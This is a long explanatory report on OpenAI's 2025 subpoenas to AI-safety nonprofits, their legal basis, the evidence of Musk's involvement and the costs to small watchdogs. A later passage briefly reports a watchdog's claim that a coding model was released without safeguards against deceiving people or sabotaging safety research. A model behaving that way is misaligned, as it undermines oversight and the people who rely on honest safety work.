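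Judges have remained wary of demands for advocacy groups' working papers. Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026) describes a 29 October 2026 ruling by Joseph Goodwin, a federal judge in West Virginia. The state's attorney general had demanded ten years of files from the West Virginia Rivers Coalition, which has 15 staff, and the climate group 350.org. He wanted their unpublished drafts, internal arguments, comments to government agencies and information about their coalition partners. He had also asked who funded them, but withdrew that demand.

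Goodwin barred the attorney general from enforcing the subpoenas for 14 days. Goodwin objected that an official who had publicly condemned the groups' advocacy now wanted to know "how they reached their views and who stood with them". OpenAI sought much the same information in its governance requests. But a state attorney general is more dangerous than a company, and Goodwin's reasoning was about the abuse of state power. OpenAI also had a lawsuit to defend, while the attorney general had not identified a single consumer who had been misled.

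A judge would very probably have narrowed the governance requests to communications with Musk and people acting for him, which other requests already covered.

### Requests about legislation

The SB 53 request would probably have failed under Rule 26, without a constitutional argument. Neither OpenAI's two counterclaims nor Musk's claims depended on anything that happened in the California legislature. Knowing whether Calvin had exchanged drafts with a senator's office could not help a jury decide whether the takeover bid was a sham.

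Only the passage about coordination with Musk had a plausible link to the case. A judge might have allowed that one question on the theory that Musk could also hurt OpenAI by supporting burdensome legislation. But the theory is weak, because the same law would apply to Musk's own company, xAI.

If a court had considered associational privilege, *Perry* might have helped Encode less than it seems to. Encode's internal discussions of how to get the bill passed would fit the Ninth Circuit's description of protected communications well. Its messages to legislators, students and former OpenAI employees might not, since these people were not all part of a core group running a campaign. For those messages, Encode would have had to rely on the broader principle from *NAACP v. Alabama* and show that people would stop talking to it if OpenAI could read what they had said, which seems plausible at least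 for former employees.

OpenAI requested LASST's documents on two bills, AB 501 and SB 1047. A judge would probably have treated the AB 501 request like the governance requests, because that bill could have blocked OpenAI's restructuring. SB 1047, the earlier safety bill, had little to do with the lawsuit. Musk endorsed it in August 2024, which gives OpenAI a slightly better excuse for asking. But he posted the endorsement publicly, so it does not justify searching a small legal group's files on the bill.

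Thezvi, who is not a lawyer, accepted that sending a subpoena was routine but distinguished that from sending one this broad because a group had filed an amicus brief. The rules largely support this distinction. If OpenAI had gone to a judge, the judge might have enforced the questions about Musk, but probably not most of the requests that made the subpoenas alarming.

### Did OpenAI ask a judge to enforce them?

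OpenAI does not appear to have asked a judge to enforce its subpoenas against any of the nonprofits. Law360's coverage of the case from late August 2025 to February 2026 includes disputes over documents, depositions and the service of subpoenas, but no motion to compel a nonprofit. Law360 could have missed one, because it doesn't report every filing and OpenAI would normally have had to file such a motion in the recipient's own district. But Johnston, Kwon and Calvin never mentioned one.

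Parties in this lawsuit did go to court when they badly wanted something from an outsider. OpenAI did so with Meta, and Musk's lawyers did so with a former executive who had briefly been OpenAI's interim chief, after process servers and investigators had tried 11 times to serve her in person. On 10 October 2025, the day Calvin published his account, Law360 reported that a magistrate judge was letting Musk send her the subpoena by FedEx.

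OpenAI may have had innocent reasons for not making the same effort with Encode. Its lawyers may have believed the group's denials or run out of time. Whatever the reason, OpenAI never had to defend its requests about donors, strategy and legislation to a judge, and the recipients never got a ruling that would have protected the next group to receive such a subpoena.

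## Whether Musk was involved, and what the timing shows

OpenAI suspected that Musk was funding or directing its nonprofit critics. If he was, there should be grants, messages or witnesses, and OpenAI had a year of litigation and a public trial in which to produce them. An old financial link to Musk has emerged for one of the seven organisations, along with unexplained secrecy at a second and almost nothing for the other five.

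### The Future of Life Institute

Musk gave FLI at least $10 million, the last of it in 2021, and has served as one of its outside advisers. He also signed FLI's March 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4.

This letter was the "moratorium" that OpenAI listed in its counterclaims as part of Musk's campaign of harassment. FLI is therefore the only recipient with known links to both Musk's money and something OpenAI had complained about in the lawsuit. OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have wanted to ask whether Musk had helped plan the letter, or whether anyone at FLI had known about xAI.

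FLI also makes grants to other organisations, so Musk's money could in principle have reached a smaller group through it. That may be why OpenAI's lawyers listed FLI beside Musk and Meta in Calvin's subpoena.

But several facts weaken the link. Musk's last known gift to FLI came about two years before 2023, when OpenAI says he began his campaign against the company. FLI no longer depended on him by then, because Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, had given it cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars in 2021. FLI had also been warning about advanced AI since before OpenAI existed, so a sponsor's influence is not needed to explain its views. In the 127 paragraphs of its counterclaims, OpenAI did not name FLI or any other advocacy group as acting for Musk.

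### Encode, the San Francisco Foundation and three others

Encode's only documented dealings with Musk's side were procedural: his lawyers consented to its amicus brief. Someone acting for Encode had presumably asked them, as they would have asked OpenAI's and Microsoft's lawyers. Gizmodo, citing the San Francisco Standard, reported that the documents on Musk and Meta that OpenAI wanted from Calvin did not exist. Kwon later confirmed that Calvin's lawyer had said some of the material did not exist. A lawyer's reply carries more weight than a denial to a journalist, because courts can punish lawyers who mislead the other side about evidence.

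OpenAI had also had Encode's brief, whose reasoning would have ruled out Musk's own bid, for seven months before it served the subpoena.

The San Francisco Foundation denied any tie to Musk when it met OpenAI's representatives. It had gone to the meeting for details of the restructuring, but Judith Bell told Field that the representatives did not answer its questions.

OpenAI had some reason to think that Musk's side valued these groups. The nonprofit coalition's appeal to California's attorney general, the San Francisco Foundation's *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), is dated 9 April, the day OpenAI filed its counterclaims. Five days later the attorney general declined to join Musk's lawsuit. He wrote that Musk had not shown that joining would benefit the public and appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Fidelity's *California attorney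 general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. The next day Musk's lawyer disputed this in a statement that cited objections from a coalition of labour and charitable organisations and from former OpenAI employees.

Outside FLI, this exchange is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's theory. After an official told Musk that his motives were suspect, his lawyer pointed to people whose motives looked better, which is the use OpenAI thought Musk had for its nonprofit critics. But the petition was public, so the lawyer could have cited it without ever speaking to the people who signed it.

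Nonprofit critics later used Musk's lawsuit too. On 6 May 2026, during the trial, EyesOnOpenAI (2026), a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic organisations, urged the attorney general to revisit his deal with OpenAI because of evidence emerging in court. Musk and the nonprofits were each drawing on the other's public material, which could explain much of the similarity between their arguments that OpenAI found suspicious.

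OpenAI could have learned less about The Midas Project from tax filings than Johnston implied. American charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names, so the group's return would have shown how much it received but not from whom. OpenAI could have very quickly checked the returns of Musk's own foundation for the seven names, but those returns wouldn't have included any personal gifts or anything he gave in 2025.

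Ekō relies on small donations from its supporters and has campaigned against Musk, which makes it an unlikely front for him. Nobody has produced evidence that Ekō or LASST took his money.

### The complaint about CANI

OpenAI had more reason to be curious about CANI, which was too new to have tax filings to inspect. KQED's *Calls Grow for OpenAI to Make Good on Its Promises* describes how the original version of CANI's bill, AB 501, would have blocked the restructuring, but legislators amended it. In her letter to the group that spring, Ann O'Leary accused Musk of "a coordinated campaign via bad-faith tactics".

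When CANI denied any link to Musk, it named two backers to Politico: Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and the family of Suchir Balaji, an OpenAI researcher who had publicly criticised the company before his death in 2024. Lessig had also filed the brief for the 12 former employees in Musk's lawsuit, so CANI did have a link to the case. But Lessig and the Balaji family had their own reasons to oppose OpenAI. Still, CANI may not have named all its funders, which weakens its answer.

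In July 2025, OpenAI reported its suspicions to the California Fair Political Practices Commission, which enforces the state's rules on lobbying disclosure. O'Leary wrote that CANI had committed "multiple violations of the Political Reform Act" and asked for an immediate investigation, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). OpenAI alleged that CANI had failed to report what it spent on lobbying for the bill and might have fabricated the identity of its leaders, ChainCatcher reported.

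If CANI's leaders were invented, that would be a serious matter and good evidence that somebody was hiding, but it would not show that it was Musk. Legislators had weakened the bill by 1 May, so OpenAI no longer needed the complaint to stop it. The company may have wanted to deter another attempt, or just to know who had paid for the first.

OpenAI's stated concern was whether groups had reported their lobbying, and a complaint to the commission was in some ways a better way to find out than a subpoena. Checking those reports is the commission's job, and it can do so without giving OpenAI a critic's private correspondence.

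It is unclear whether the commission ever opened an investigation. OpenAI would have had good reason to publicise a finding against CANI, but it is not known to have done so.

### The trial and the fate of the counterclaims

Musk testified for three days at the 2026 trial. Jared Birchall and Shivon Zilis, the two associates named in OpenAI's subpoena to Calvin, also testified. Press coverage describes evidence about OpenAI's early years, Musk's donations and the founders' fight over control, but no testimony that Musk funded or directed any of the seven groups.

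That silence is only modest evidence in the groups' favour, because neither side had to settle the question to win. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, the judge divided the trial into a liability phase and a remedies phase, both concerning Musk's claims. The jurors decided only that he had sued too late.

But OpenAI wanted the jury to hear about Musk's motives. Its lawyers tried to introduce some of his messages, arguing that they tended to prove he was suing "to attack a competitor and its principals". The judge refused because the lawyers should have offered the messages while Musk was testifying, according to ABC7 News. Proof that Musk had secretly paid one of OpenAI's critics would have supported the same argument, so the lawyers had a reason to use any they had.

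Kwon had another opportunity to link Musk to the groups in his April 2026 letter to the two attorneys general. He wrote that Musk had "repeatedly attempted – and failed – to wrest control of the nonprofit for his personal gain", Bloomberg Law reported. None of OpenAI's reported accusations that week concerned an outside nonprofit. OpenAI may hold evidence that court confidentiality rules prevent it from publishing, but six months after discovery closed, it had not publicly linked Musk to any of the groups' campaigns.

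In May 2025, OpenAI argued that the court should hear its counterclaims in the expedited trial instead of putting them on hold, Reuters reported. In August, the court rejected Musk's request to dismiss the counterclaims, but the trial went ahead without them.

No court appears to have decided OpenAI's counterclaims by December 2026, and OpenAI may have less interest in pursuing them now that it has defeated Musk's claims. The alleged campaign that OpenAI gave as its reason for questioning the nonprofits therefore remains unproven. Whether any of the nonprofits took part in it is a separate question.

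### The subpoenas and the calendar

Some critics have inferred a motive from the timing. OpenAI was questioning its opponents while California was debating SB 53 and two attorneys general were deciding whether to allow the company's restructuring.

| 2025 | OpenAI's demands | Musk lawsuit | Restructuring | California bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April–May | Letter to CANI | 9 April: OpenAI files its counterclaims | 9 April: coalition petitions attorney general; 5 May: OpenAI says nonprofit will keep control | AB 501 weakened by 1 May |
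| June–July | 18 June: Meta subpoenaed; by July: attempted subpoena of CANI, then complaint to the commission | 9 July: court allows discovery on the takeover bid | Attorneys general continue their review | SB 53 before the legislature |
| August | Encode and Calvin; The Midas Project and Johnston (19 August); Tegmark | 12 August: counterclaims survive; 29 August: magistrate judge postpones discovery on the bid | Review continues; open letter organised by The Midas Project | SB 53 before the legislature |
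| September–October | Ekō, after the 29 August ruling; FLI (2 October) | By 10 October: discovery closed, according to Kwon | 28 October: restructuring completed | 13 September: SB 53 passes; 29 September: Newsom signs it |

The dates when OpenAI served LASST and the San Francisco Foundation are not known. Newsmax reported that OpenAI had tried to subpoena CANI by July, which makes CANI the earliest known target among the nonprofits.

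OpenAI has itself used timing as evidence of intent. In its counterclaims, it argued that Musk made his bid while its board was considering the restructuring and talking to both attorneys general, and that the timing was "evidently intended to be maximally disruptive". Its critics could make the same argument about subpoenas that arrived while the attorneys general were still deliberating.

The timing of the subpoenas is weak evidence against OpenAI, because the review lasted so long. California's attorney general wrote to the company in December 2024, asking for a reply by 8 January, and The Markup (2025) reported later in January that his office called the matter "an ongoing investigation". The review ended with the restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI filed its counterclaims in April and discovery closed by 10 October, so any subpoena it sent to support them would have arrived during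 the review. Nearly any such subpoena would also have arrived while the legislature was considering SB 53, which it did for most of the year.

The lawsuit provides an ordinary explanation for why the subpoenas came in August. On 9 July the court allowed discovery about the takeover bid, and within weeks OpenAI was asking Calvin about it. Waiting for Newsom to sign SB 53 would have used up nearly all the time the lawyers had left, though they could have omitted the bill from the subpoena.

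The subpoena that OpenAI served on Calvin in early August asked about Musk's involvement in an open letter that The Midas Project had organised that same month. OpenAI's lawyers must have written at least that request very soon after the letter appeared. A dated draft would show whether the letter prompted the subpoenas or the lawyers already had a subpoena ready and added a question about the latest campaign.

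The subpoenas to Ekō and FLI are harder to explain, because OpenAI served them after the court had postponed discovery on the bid. The ruling did not forbid questions about Musk's funding of nonprofits, so OpenAI was not defying it. But the ruling should have made OpenAI's lawyers more careful about what they asked of outsiders.

FLI's subpoena arrived three days after Newsom signed SB 53, too late to affect the bill. It was also almost too late to be useful in the lawsuit, since according to Kwon, discovery closed before FLI's deadline to object. Lawyers do sometimes send requests just before a deadline to avoid losing the chance, and OpenAI had already subpoenaed FLI's president in August. But if OpenAI seriously wanted FLI's records, it would have done better to request them in the summer, when it still had time to negotiate or go to a judge.

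### What each explanation would lead one to expect

If OpenAI was mainly looking for evidence of Musk's involvement, it should have started with the groups most likely to be connected to him. To some extent it did, since CANI came first and Tegmark was among those served in August. But it left FLI itself until October, and it is not known to have gone to court to enforce its subpoenas against FLI or CANI, its two best leads. Musk's possible involvement also doesn't explain why Calvin had to produce everything he had on SB 53.

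A company that wanted to burden its critics would not have needed to enforce the subpoenas, because they took up the recipients' time and required legal help as soon as they arrived. That motive fits OpenAI's silence after Encode objected and its very broad requests to The Midas Project, whose only employee was the person best placed to embarrass OpenAI about the restructuring. It fits the choice of the San Francisco Foundation less well, because a large philanthropy is much harder to wear down, and it doesn't explain why OpenAI apparently left other prominent opponents alone.

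If OpenAI wanted to learn its opponents' strategy, that would explain why it chose to subpoena the San Francisco Foundation. But it would have needed the documents before the attorneys general decided in October, and there is no sign that it pressed for them.

Careless lawyering accounts for the late subpoena to FLI and the lack of follow-up, though not for the tailored questions about legislation.

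The subpoenas probably had more than one cause. OpenAI seems to have really suspected that Musk was involved, though it had little evidence for most of these groups, and its lawyers used a template that was far too broad. The requests about legislation are the best reason to think that someone also had another purpose, but we can't tell from them whether that person was an outside lawyer who thought more questions were better or an executive who wanted to know what Encode was telling legislators.

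The answer is probably in OpenAI's internal documents. The most useful would be the list of groups it considered subpoenaing, with its reasons for including or excluding each, and the drafts that show who added the question about SB 53. Attorney-client privilege would protect much of this, and nobody can demand the rest while no dispute over the subpoenas is before a judge. Messages among the policy staff might be easier to obtain, if the staff discussed the subpoenas without asking for legal advice. A message in which a staff member looked forward to reading Encode's correspondence with legislators would badly damage Kwon's account, while one that gave specific grounds for suspecting Musk's involvement in the bill would support it.

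Whether Musk funded these groups may be easier to settle. His foundation's 2025 tax return, due in 2026, will list any grants it made to them that year. But only the groups' donor records, or Musk's own, could rule out a gift through an intermediary.

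## What legal pressure does to small watchdogs

A subpoena can cost a watchdog money, time and supporters even if it hands over no documents. Encode refused to produce any, and Tyler Johnston did not give OpenAI everything it wanted from The Midas Project. Both groups still had to find lawyers, and Johnston says the episode left his group unable to buy insurance.

### The cost of refusing

Even before deciding how to respond, the recipient of a subpoena must stop deleting anything that might be relevant and work out what each request covers. If it wants to object, it must do so in writing within about two weeks. OpenAI added to this work by subpoenaing Calvin and Johnston as well as their organisations, because a lawyer then also had to consider the two men's personal phones and email accounts.

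Encode found outside lawyers who worked for free. Calvin told Field that this saved the three-person group thousands of dollars, or tens of thousands. The estimate is loose, but no other recipient seems to have given a figure. Encode also refused to comply, and complying would have cost more.

A small group can't count on free legal help. Law firms have to turn away clients whose interests conflict with those of existing clients, and OpenAI, Microsoft and Musk's companies probably employ many of the large firms that do this kind of work. Encode had free lawyers, but the subpoena still took up staff time. Calvin is a lawyer himself, but any time he spent on the subpoena took him away from SB 53, which was then in its last weeks before the legislature.

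### What a full answer would have taken

The Midas Project had much less to spare than Encode. In *The Midas Project*, a Manifund appeal for donations apparently written in late 2024, Johnston described himself as the group's only full-time employee. He had about $50,000 in the bank and in pending grants, which he expected to last about a year. He thought another $30,000 would be enough to hire a second person.

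Johnston later said in an interview quoted by Landymore that OpenAI wanted every text message and document that "in any way related to OpenAI's restructuring". To comply, he would have had to collect emails, texts, drafts, interview notes and the records of an open letter with more than 10,000 signatures. Searching for "OpenAI" would hardly have reduced the number of documents, since the group had just published a 50-page report on the company.

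Someone would then have had to read it all and decide whether each item fell under a request, whether it contained legal advice and whether it would identify a confidential source. If there were 10,000 items, which is only a guess, reviewing them at a minute each would have taken 167 hours, or a little over four working weeks, during which The Midas Project would have done almost nothing else.

Published figures give a rough idea of what lawyers and technicians would have charged. In *Legal Voice v. Stormans*, the case about a subpoena to a nonparty women's rights group, the group's costs were about $20,000. *Where the Money Goes* (2012), a RAND Corporation study by Nicholas Pace and Laura Zakaras, found that producing documents typically cost large companies around $18,000 per gigabyte reviewed, with the middle half of cases ranging from $12,000 to $30,000. Review by lawyers accounted for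 nearly three quarters of the spending.

If Johnston had two gigabytes of material, which is also a guess, RAND's figures would put the cost at $24,000 to $60,000. Together with *Legal Voice*, that suggests a range of about $20,000 to $60,000 for a group that took in less than $75,000 in 2024. Even $20,000 would have paid for nearly five months of The Midas Project's work at the scale Johnston described in his appeal, or covered two thirds of what he needed to hire a second employee.

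These figures may be too high for 2025. The companies RAND studied were very large, RAND's data are old, and software can now do much of the first reading cheaply. But a watchdog might hesitate to run its sources' interviews through a commercial AI service, particularly one made by OpenAI.

Johnston could have answered a question about Musk's money in a moment. The Decoder quotes the reply he would have given as "man I wish". He was never likely to bear the full burden of the subpoena, because he soon learned that he could refuse some of the requests. A founder who didn't know this, or who couldn't find a lawyer in time, might have started copying files.

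### Insurance

After the subpoenas arrived, Johnston tried to buy what Field calls legal insurance. Every insurer he approached turned him down, and at least one told him it was worried about the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. In Landymore's slightly different account, insurance brokers refused to cover the group because of press coverage of the subpoena. It is not publicly known how many companies Johnston approached, exactly what type of policy he sought, or whether he has found cover since.

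Johnston does not seem to have lost an existing insurance policy. A new one probably would not have covered the subpoenas he had already received, because insurers usually exclude disputes that a customer knows about when applying. He would have needed it for future disputes, such as a defamation suit over one of his reports. Without insurance, even a weak lawsuit could use up the money that pays his salary.

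The evidence that OpenAI caused this is good for one insurer and weaker for the rest. A tiny organisation that publicly accuses very rich companies of misconduct might have struggled to find cover anyway, and there is no known application from before August 2025 to compare. Johnston was also fairly careful about motive, saying that making a group uninsurable would be one way to constrain its speech and that "maybe that's what's happened to us". OpenAI may never have thought about his insurance, but a lawsuit or subpoena against a small critic can have this effect whether or not the case has merit.

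### Sources and donors

People who leak to a watchdog have to decide whether to trust it before they know how it will respond to a subpoena. According to Johnston, OpenAI asked about every former employee his group had spoken to and what the group had told them. Someone at OpenAI who read this in the press would have learned that the company was looking for such conversations, and would have had to trust a group with one employee to keep their own conversations from the company.

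No source is known to have stopped talking to The Midas Project or Encode. But people who decide not to talk have little reason to announce it, and a watchdog might never learn that they had considered getting in touch.

In his Manifund appeal, Johnston wrote that institutional funders already found his work difficult to support because it was "so adversarial", and he mentioned legal risk in particular. He therefore depended mainly on individuals. The group takes no direct corporate contributions from the industries it monitors and no money from their leaders, according to its page on a donation site, *The Midas Project*. This policy protects its independence but rules out some of the richest people who care about AI. OpenAI's request for every donor's name and gift could have worried the individuals the group relied on, and the subpoena would have confirmed the institutions' fears about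 legal risk.

Other donors give openly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $516,000 for Encode and $150,000 for LASST, all from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. LASST's total includes $50,000 that depended on matching donations from other people. Because the list is public, OpenAI's request did not threaten Tallinn's privacy.

Tallinn also helped found FLI and was an early investor in Anthropic, which makes him the kind of donor OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary was asking about when she spoke of stakes in competitors. OpenAI's questions about funders are therefore more reasonable than its critics usually allow, though this has no bearing on Musk. The critics' world is also small. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, was not a detached observer of the dispute. He was one of three evaluators in the part of the process that recommended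 $504,000 of Encode's total, though the fund does not publish how much each evaluator recommended.

### Have the critics gone quiet?

A chilling effect occurs when people hold back lawful speech because they fear legal or other consequences. According to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), several of the groups alleged that OpenAI had used intimidation to silence them. If OpenAI did intend to silence them, it failed with the recipients whose later work is easiest to follow.

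The Midas Project has probably become more troublesome to OpenAI since the subpoenas. In February 2026 it accused the company of breaking SB 53, the law OpenAI had demanded Calvin's documents about. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the accusation in detail. It concerned a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's own safety framework required extra safeguards at that rating to prevent the model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them.

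OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguously worded and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also operate on their own for long periods. It believed this model could not, but acknowledged that it had no definitive test. Calvin wrote on X that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me". California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

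In September The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law at least three times that year. In May OpenAI had published a new framework, promising to place each model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers, including loss of human control. It then released GPT-5.6, a GPT-5.6 preview, and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with the law, and pointed to assessments it had made under its older framework. The Midas Project says that framework does not cover loss of control.

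OpenAI answered both accusations through the press and is not known to have taken legal action over either. Whether or not The Midas Project is right about the law, it made these detailed complaints after OpenAI subpoenaed it in 2025. The group also looked beyond OpenAI. *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) investigated similar posts in which more than a dozen conservative influencers opposed a bill to restrict exports of AI chips to China.

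FLI also kept campaigning. In October 2025, weeks after OpenAI served its subpoena, FLI published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Less is publicly known about Ekō's and CANI's work on OpenAI since then.

This record is good evidence that the subpoenas did not silence Johnston or Calvin, but it shows little about whether their sources kept talking. Johnston's SB 53 complaints are based on OpenAI's published frameworks and safety reports, and his investigation of the influencers began with public posts. He could have done all this work even if every confidential source inside OpenAI had stopped speaking to him. The OpenAI Files, which used such sources, came out before the subpoenas.

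Calvin kept quiet about the SB 53 request until the bill was law. By his account this was tactical, so it isn't a chilling effect in the usual sense. Even so, the subpoena created a subject he thought it unwise to discuss while legislators were voting.

#### Did the publicity help?

The attention helped the subpoena recipients find one another, led current and former OpenAI staff to defend them, and gave journalists a reason to call them the next time OpenAI released a model. Whether it also brought them money is much less clear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 list includes awards to Encode and LASST but doesn't give the month of either decision, and the fund had already paid part of both awards as advance grants. The Midas Project, which had received $31,000 from the fund in an earlier round, is not on the list, but it may not have applied. One online fundraiser for The Midas Project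 and LASST had collected $490 from five people.

If Landymore is right that press coverage put off the insurance brokers, speaking out won Johnston sympathy but also made his organisation harder to insure. Encode had already sent its objection when Calvin posted his account, so the publicity came too late to help with its most urgent problem.

#### The groups nobody can count

The known subpoena recipients are a poor sample for measuring fear. They became known because they, or people close to them, were willing to talk. The sample therefore leaves out any group that received a subpoena and quietly dropped the subject, any foundation that decided against funding a new watchdog, and any researcher who thought about starting one and took another job.

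It might take little to close a small watchdog like the Midas Project. Before the group had received any subpoena, Johnston wrote in his Manifund appeal that he might close it rather than run it at its existing size indefinitely. An unexpected bill and one hesitant donor could be enough to make a founder in that position give up, even one who isn't terrified.

The best available sign of wider fear is still that nonprofit leaders wanted anonymity from Zeff, though OpenAI may not have been the only cause. A better test would be to ask researchers and funders which projects they have cancelled since the subpoenas, and why. Social media researchers have tried something like this.

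### What happened to other technology monitors

Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, told Field that OpenAI was following "in the footsteps of the Metas and the Amazons". Earlier conflicts between technology companies, politicians and the people who monitor online platforms have had more time to develop, and some did much more damage than OpenAI's subpoenas are known to have done.

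#### The Center for Countering Digital Hate

X Corp. sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) in July 2023, after the nonprofit reported on hate speech on Musk's platform. X accused CCDH of breaking the site's terms by collecting posts automatically, and blamed it for tens of millions of dollars in losses as advertisers left. Charles Breyer, a federal judge in San Francisco, dismissed the case in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". He relied partly on California's anti-SLAPP law, which allows early dismissal of lawsuits brought mainly to burden someone for speaking on a public matter. X appealed.

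CCDH's total legal costs are not public. It kept publishing critical reports about X, and in that respect it resembles The Midas Project. But the suit worried other researchers. In November 2023, Reuters reported on a survey by the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, in which researchers described more than 100 studies of X that they had cancelled, suspended or changed. Most respondents feared that X would sue them over their findings or use of its data.

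X had also started charging very high prices for data that academics used to get cheaply or for free, so many of those studies would have stopped even without a lawsuit. Still, people whom X had never sued reported fear in the survey, an effect that one would miss by looking only at CCDH.

#### Media Matters

Media Matters, the watchdog whose donor records X demanded in Texas, has suffered most. X sued it in November 2023 and brought further cases in Ireland and Singapore. Media Matters laid off more than a dozen people in May 2024. By July 2025, according to The New York Times, it had incurred about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months and had considered closing. The Texas case had not yet gone to trial.

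Responding to a nonparty subpoena costs far less than defending several lawsuits. But the Federal Trade Commission's investigation of Media Matters is a closer parallel, because it began with a demand for documents. In May 2025 the agency asked the group for a wide range of records, including those on its dealings with other organisations that monitor online content. Sparkle Sooknanan, a federal judge in Washington, blocked the demand that August while the case continued. She found that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting, and that Media Matters had decided not to pursue some stories about the agency, its chairman and Musk.

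This is better evidence of a chilling effect than anything yet public about OpenAI's subpoenas, because a watchdog dropped particular stories after receiving a demand for documents. But the evidence is imperfect because Media Matters had to show that it was suffering harm to win the order, X's lawsuits had already exhausted the group, and the demand came from a government agency, which has powers OpenAI lacks.

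#### New York University's Ad Observatory

The Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising, asked volunteers to install a browser extension that copied the ads Facebook (now Meta) showed them, along with information about why they were seeing them. In October 2020 the company sent the researchers a letter demanding that they stop, and they refused. Facebook never sued, but in August 2021 it disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its ad archive and to a tool for tracking the spread of posts.

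Facebook said an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission required it to protect users' privacy. The agency responded within days that the agreement didn't prevent the company from making exceptions for good-faith research. Nobody has published a figure for the university's legal costs. The main damage was to the research, because Facebook controlled the data the researchers needed.

OpenAI has less power of this kind over The Midas Project, which can keep working as long as companies publish safety reports and people talk to it. Watchdogs that test AI models directly are in a weaker position, because a company could close their accounts without a subpoena or a judge.

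#### The Stanford Internet Observatory

The Stanford Internet Observatory shrank even though it had a rich university behind it. It studied the spread of false claims online, including claims about the 2020 election. The House Judiciary Committee, led by the Republican Jim Jordan, accused it of helping the government censor conservatives and subpoenaed Stanford in April 2023. Private plaintiffs also sued. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported in June 2024 that the disputes had cost the university millions of dollars.

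By then the observatory's founding director had left, Stanford had not renewed the contract of its best-known researcher, and most of the remaining staff were leaving or looking for other jobs. The observatory's work on elections ended, though its research on child safety continued. Stanford denied that it had dismantled the observatory because of outside pressure, and said that the observatory's original grants were running out. Outside pressure and the loss of grants could both have contributed. A programme under investigation is harder to raise money for, and a university may be less willing to rescue one that brings it lawsuits.

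Stanford's experience suggests that an organisation's size doesn't reliably predict how well it will resist legal pressure. A university can afford lawyers, but its administrators may decide that a controversial programme isn't worth the trouble. Johnston has hardly any money, but nobody above him can cancel his work.

### Legal action against AI critics since October 2025

No AI company appears to have sent watchdogs a comparable batch of subpoenas since October 2025, and none is publicly known to have sued a watchdog over its research. But a subpoena doesn't have to appear on a public court docket unless someone contests it, so there could be others that the recipients haven't disclosed.

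The authorities have acted against people who protest at OpenAI's offices, but for trespass and obstruction rather than for writing critical reports. San Francisco prosecutors charged members of Stop AI for blocking the company's entrance. In November 2025, while that case was pending, an investigator for their public defenders served Altman with a subpoena as he sat on stage at a theatre. *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that 13 students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours in August 2026 before being removed, and that police made arrests.

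The US government's action against CCDH's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, came closer to punishing research. In December 2025 the State Department announced visa bans on Ahmed and four other Europeans, whom it accused of pressing American platforms to censor speech. Ahmed is British but is a permanent US resident, so he faced possible deportation. He sued, and a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining him.

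CCDH also monitors AI products. Four months earlier, it had published a study in which researchers posing as 13-year-olds got advice from ChatGPT on drugs, dieting and self-harm. The government's complaint was about social media, and there is no sign that this study or OpenAI had anything to do with it. But when an organisation monitors both kinds of company, a legal threat over one part of its work takes money and attention from the other.

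## What could protect independent monitoring

OpenAI's subpoenas caused harm without a judge ruling on any of them. The most useful protections in 2025 would therefore have been ones that took effect early, which most of the legal protections available now do not.

### Court review before a subpoena goes out

Courts could require a party to get a judge's permission before it subpoenas an advocacy group. The party's lawyers would file the draft requests and explain how the group is connected to the case and why they can't get the documents from the other side. The judge could then narrow the requests before the group had to hire a lawyer. Rule 45, the federal rule on subpoenas, doesn't require this, but a judge can impose it in a single lawsuit through a protective order, which limits discovery to prevent abuse. Requiring it in every case would mean amending Rule 45, which usually takes years.

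The US Justice Department has a similar policy for its own lawyers. They may subpoena the news media only when the information is essential and they have tried all reasonable alternatives, according to Boutrous, Dore and colleagues in *9th Circuit*, a guide to press law in the western states.

This kind of review would probably have helped more in 2025 than any other legal reform. OpenAI's lawyers would have had to explain to a judge in Oakland how SB 53 related to Musk's takeover bid, and they might well have dropped the request instead. The judge would probably still have allowed the questions to FLI about Musk.

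Review would take up judges' time, and it could hurt honest litigants close to a discovery deadline. If the judge heard only from the party seeking the documents, some bad requests would still get through. Courts would also have to decide who counts as an advocacy group.

### Making the sender pay

Fee-shifting, which makes one side pay the other's legal costs, is meant to compensate recipients of bad subpoenas and discourage future ones. Federal courts can already order it, but a dispute over a protest at a Michigan church shows how limited that power is.

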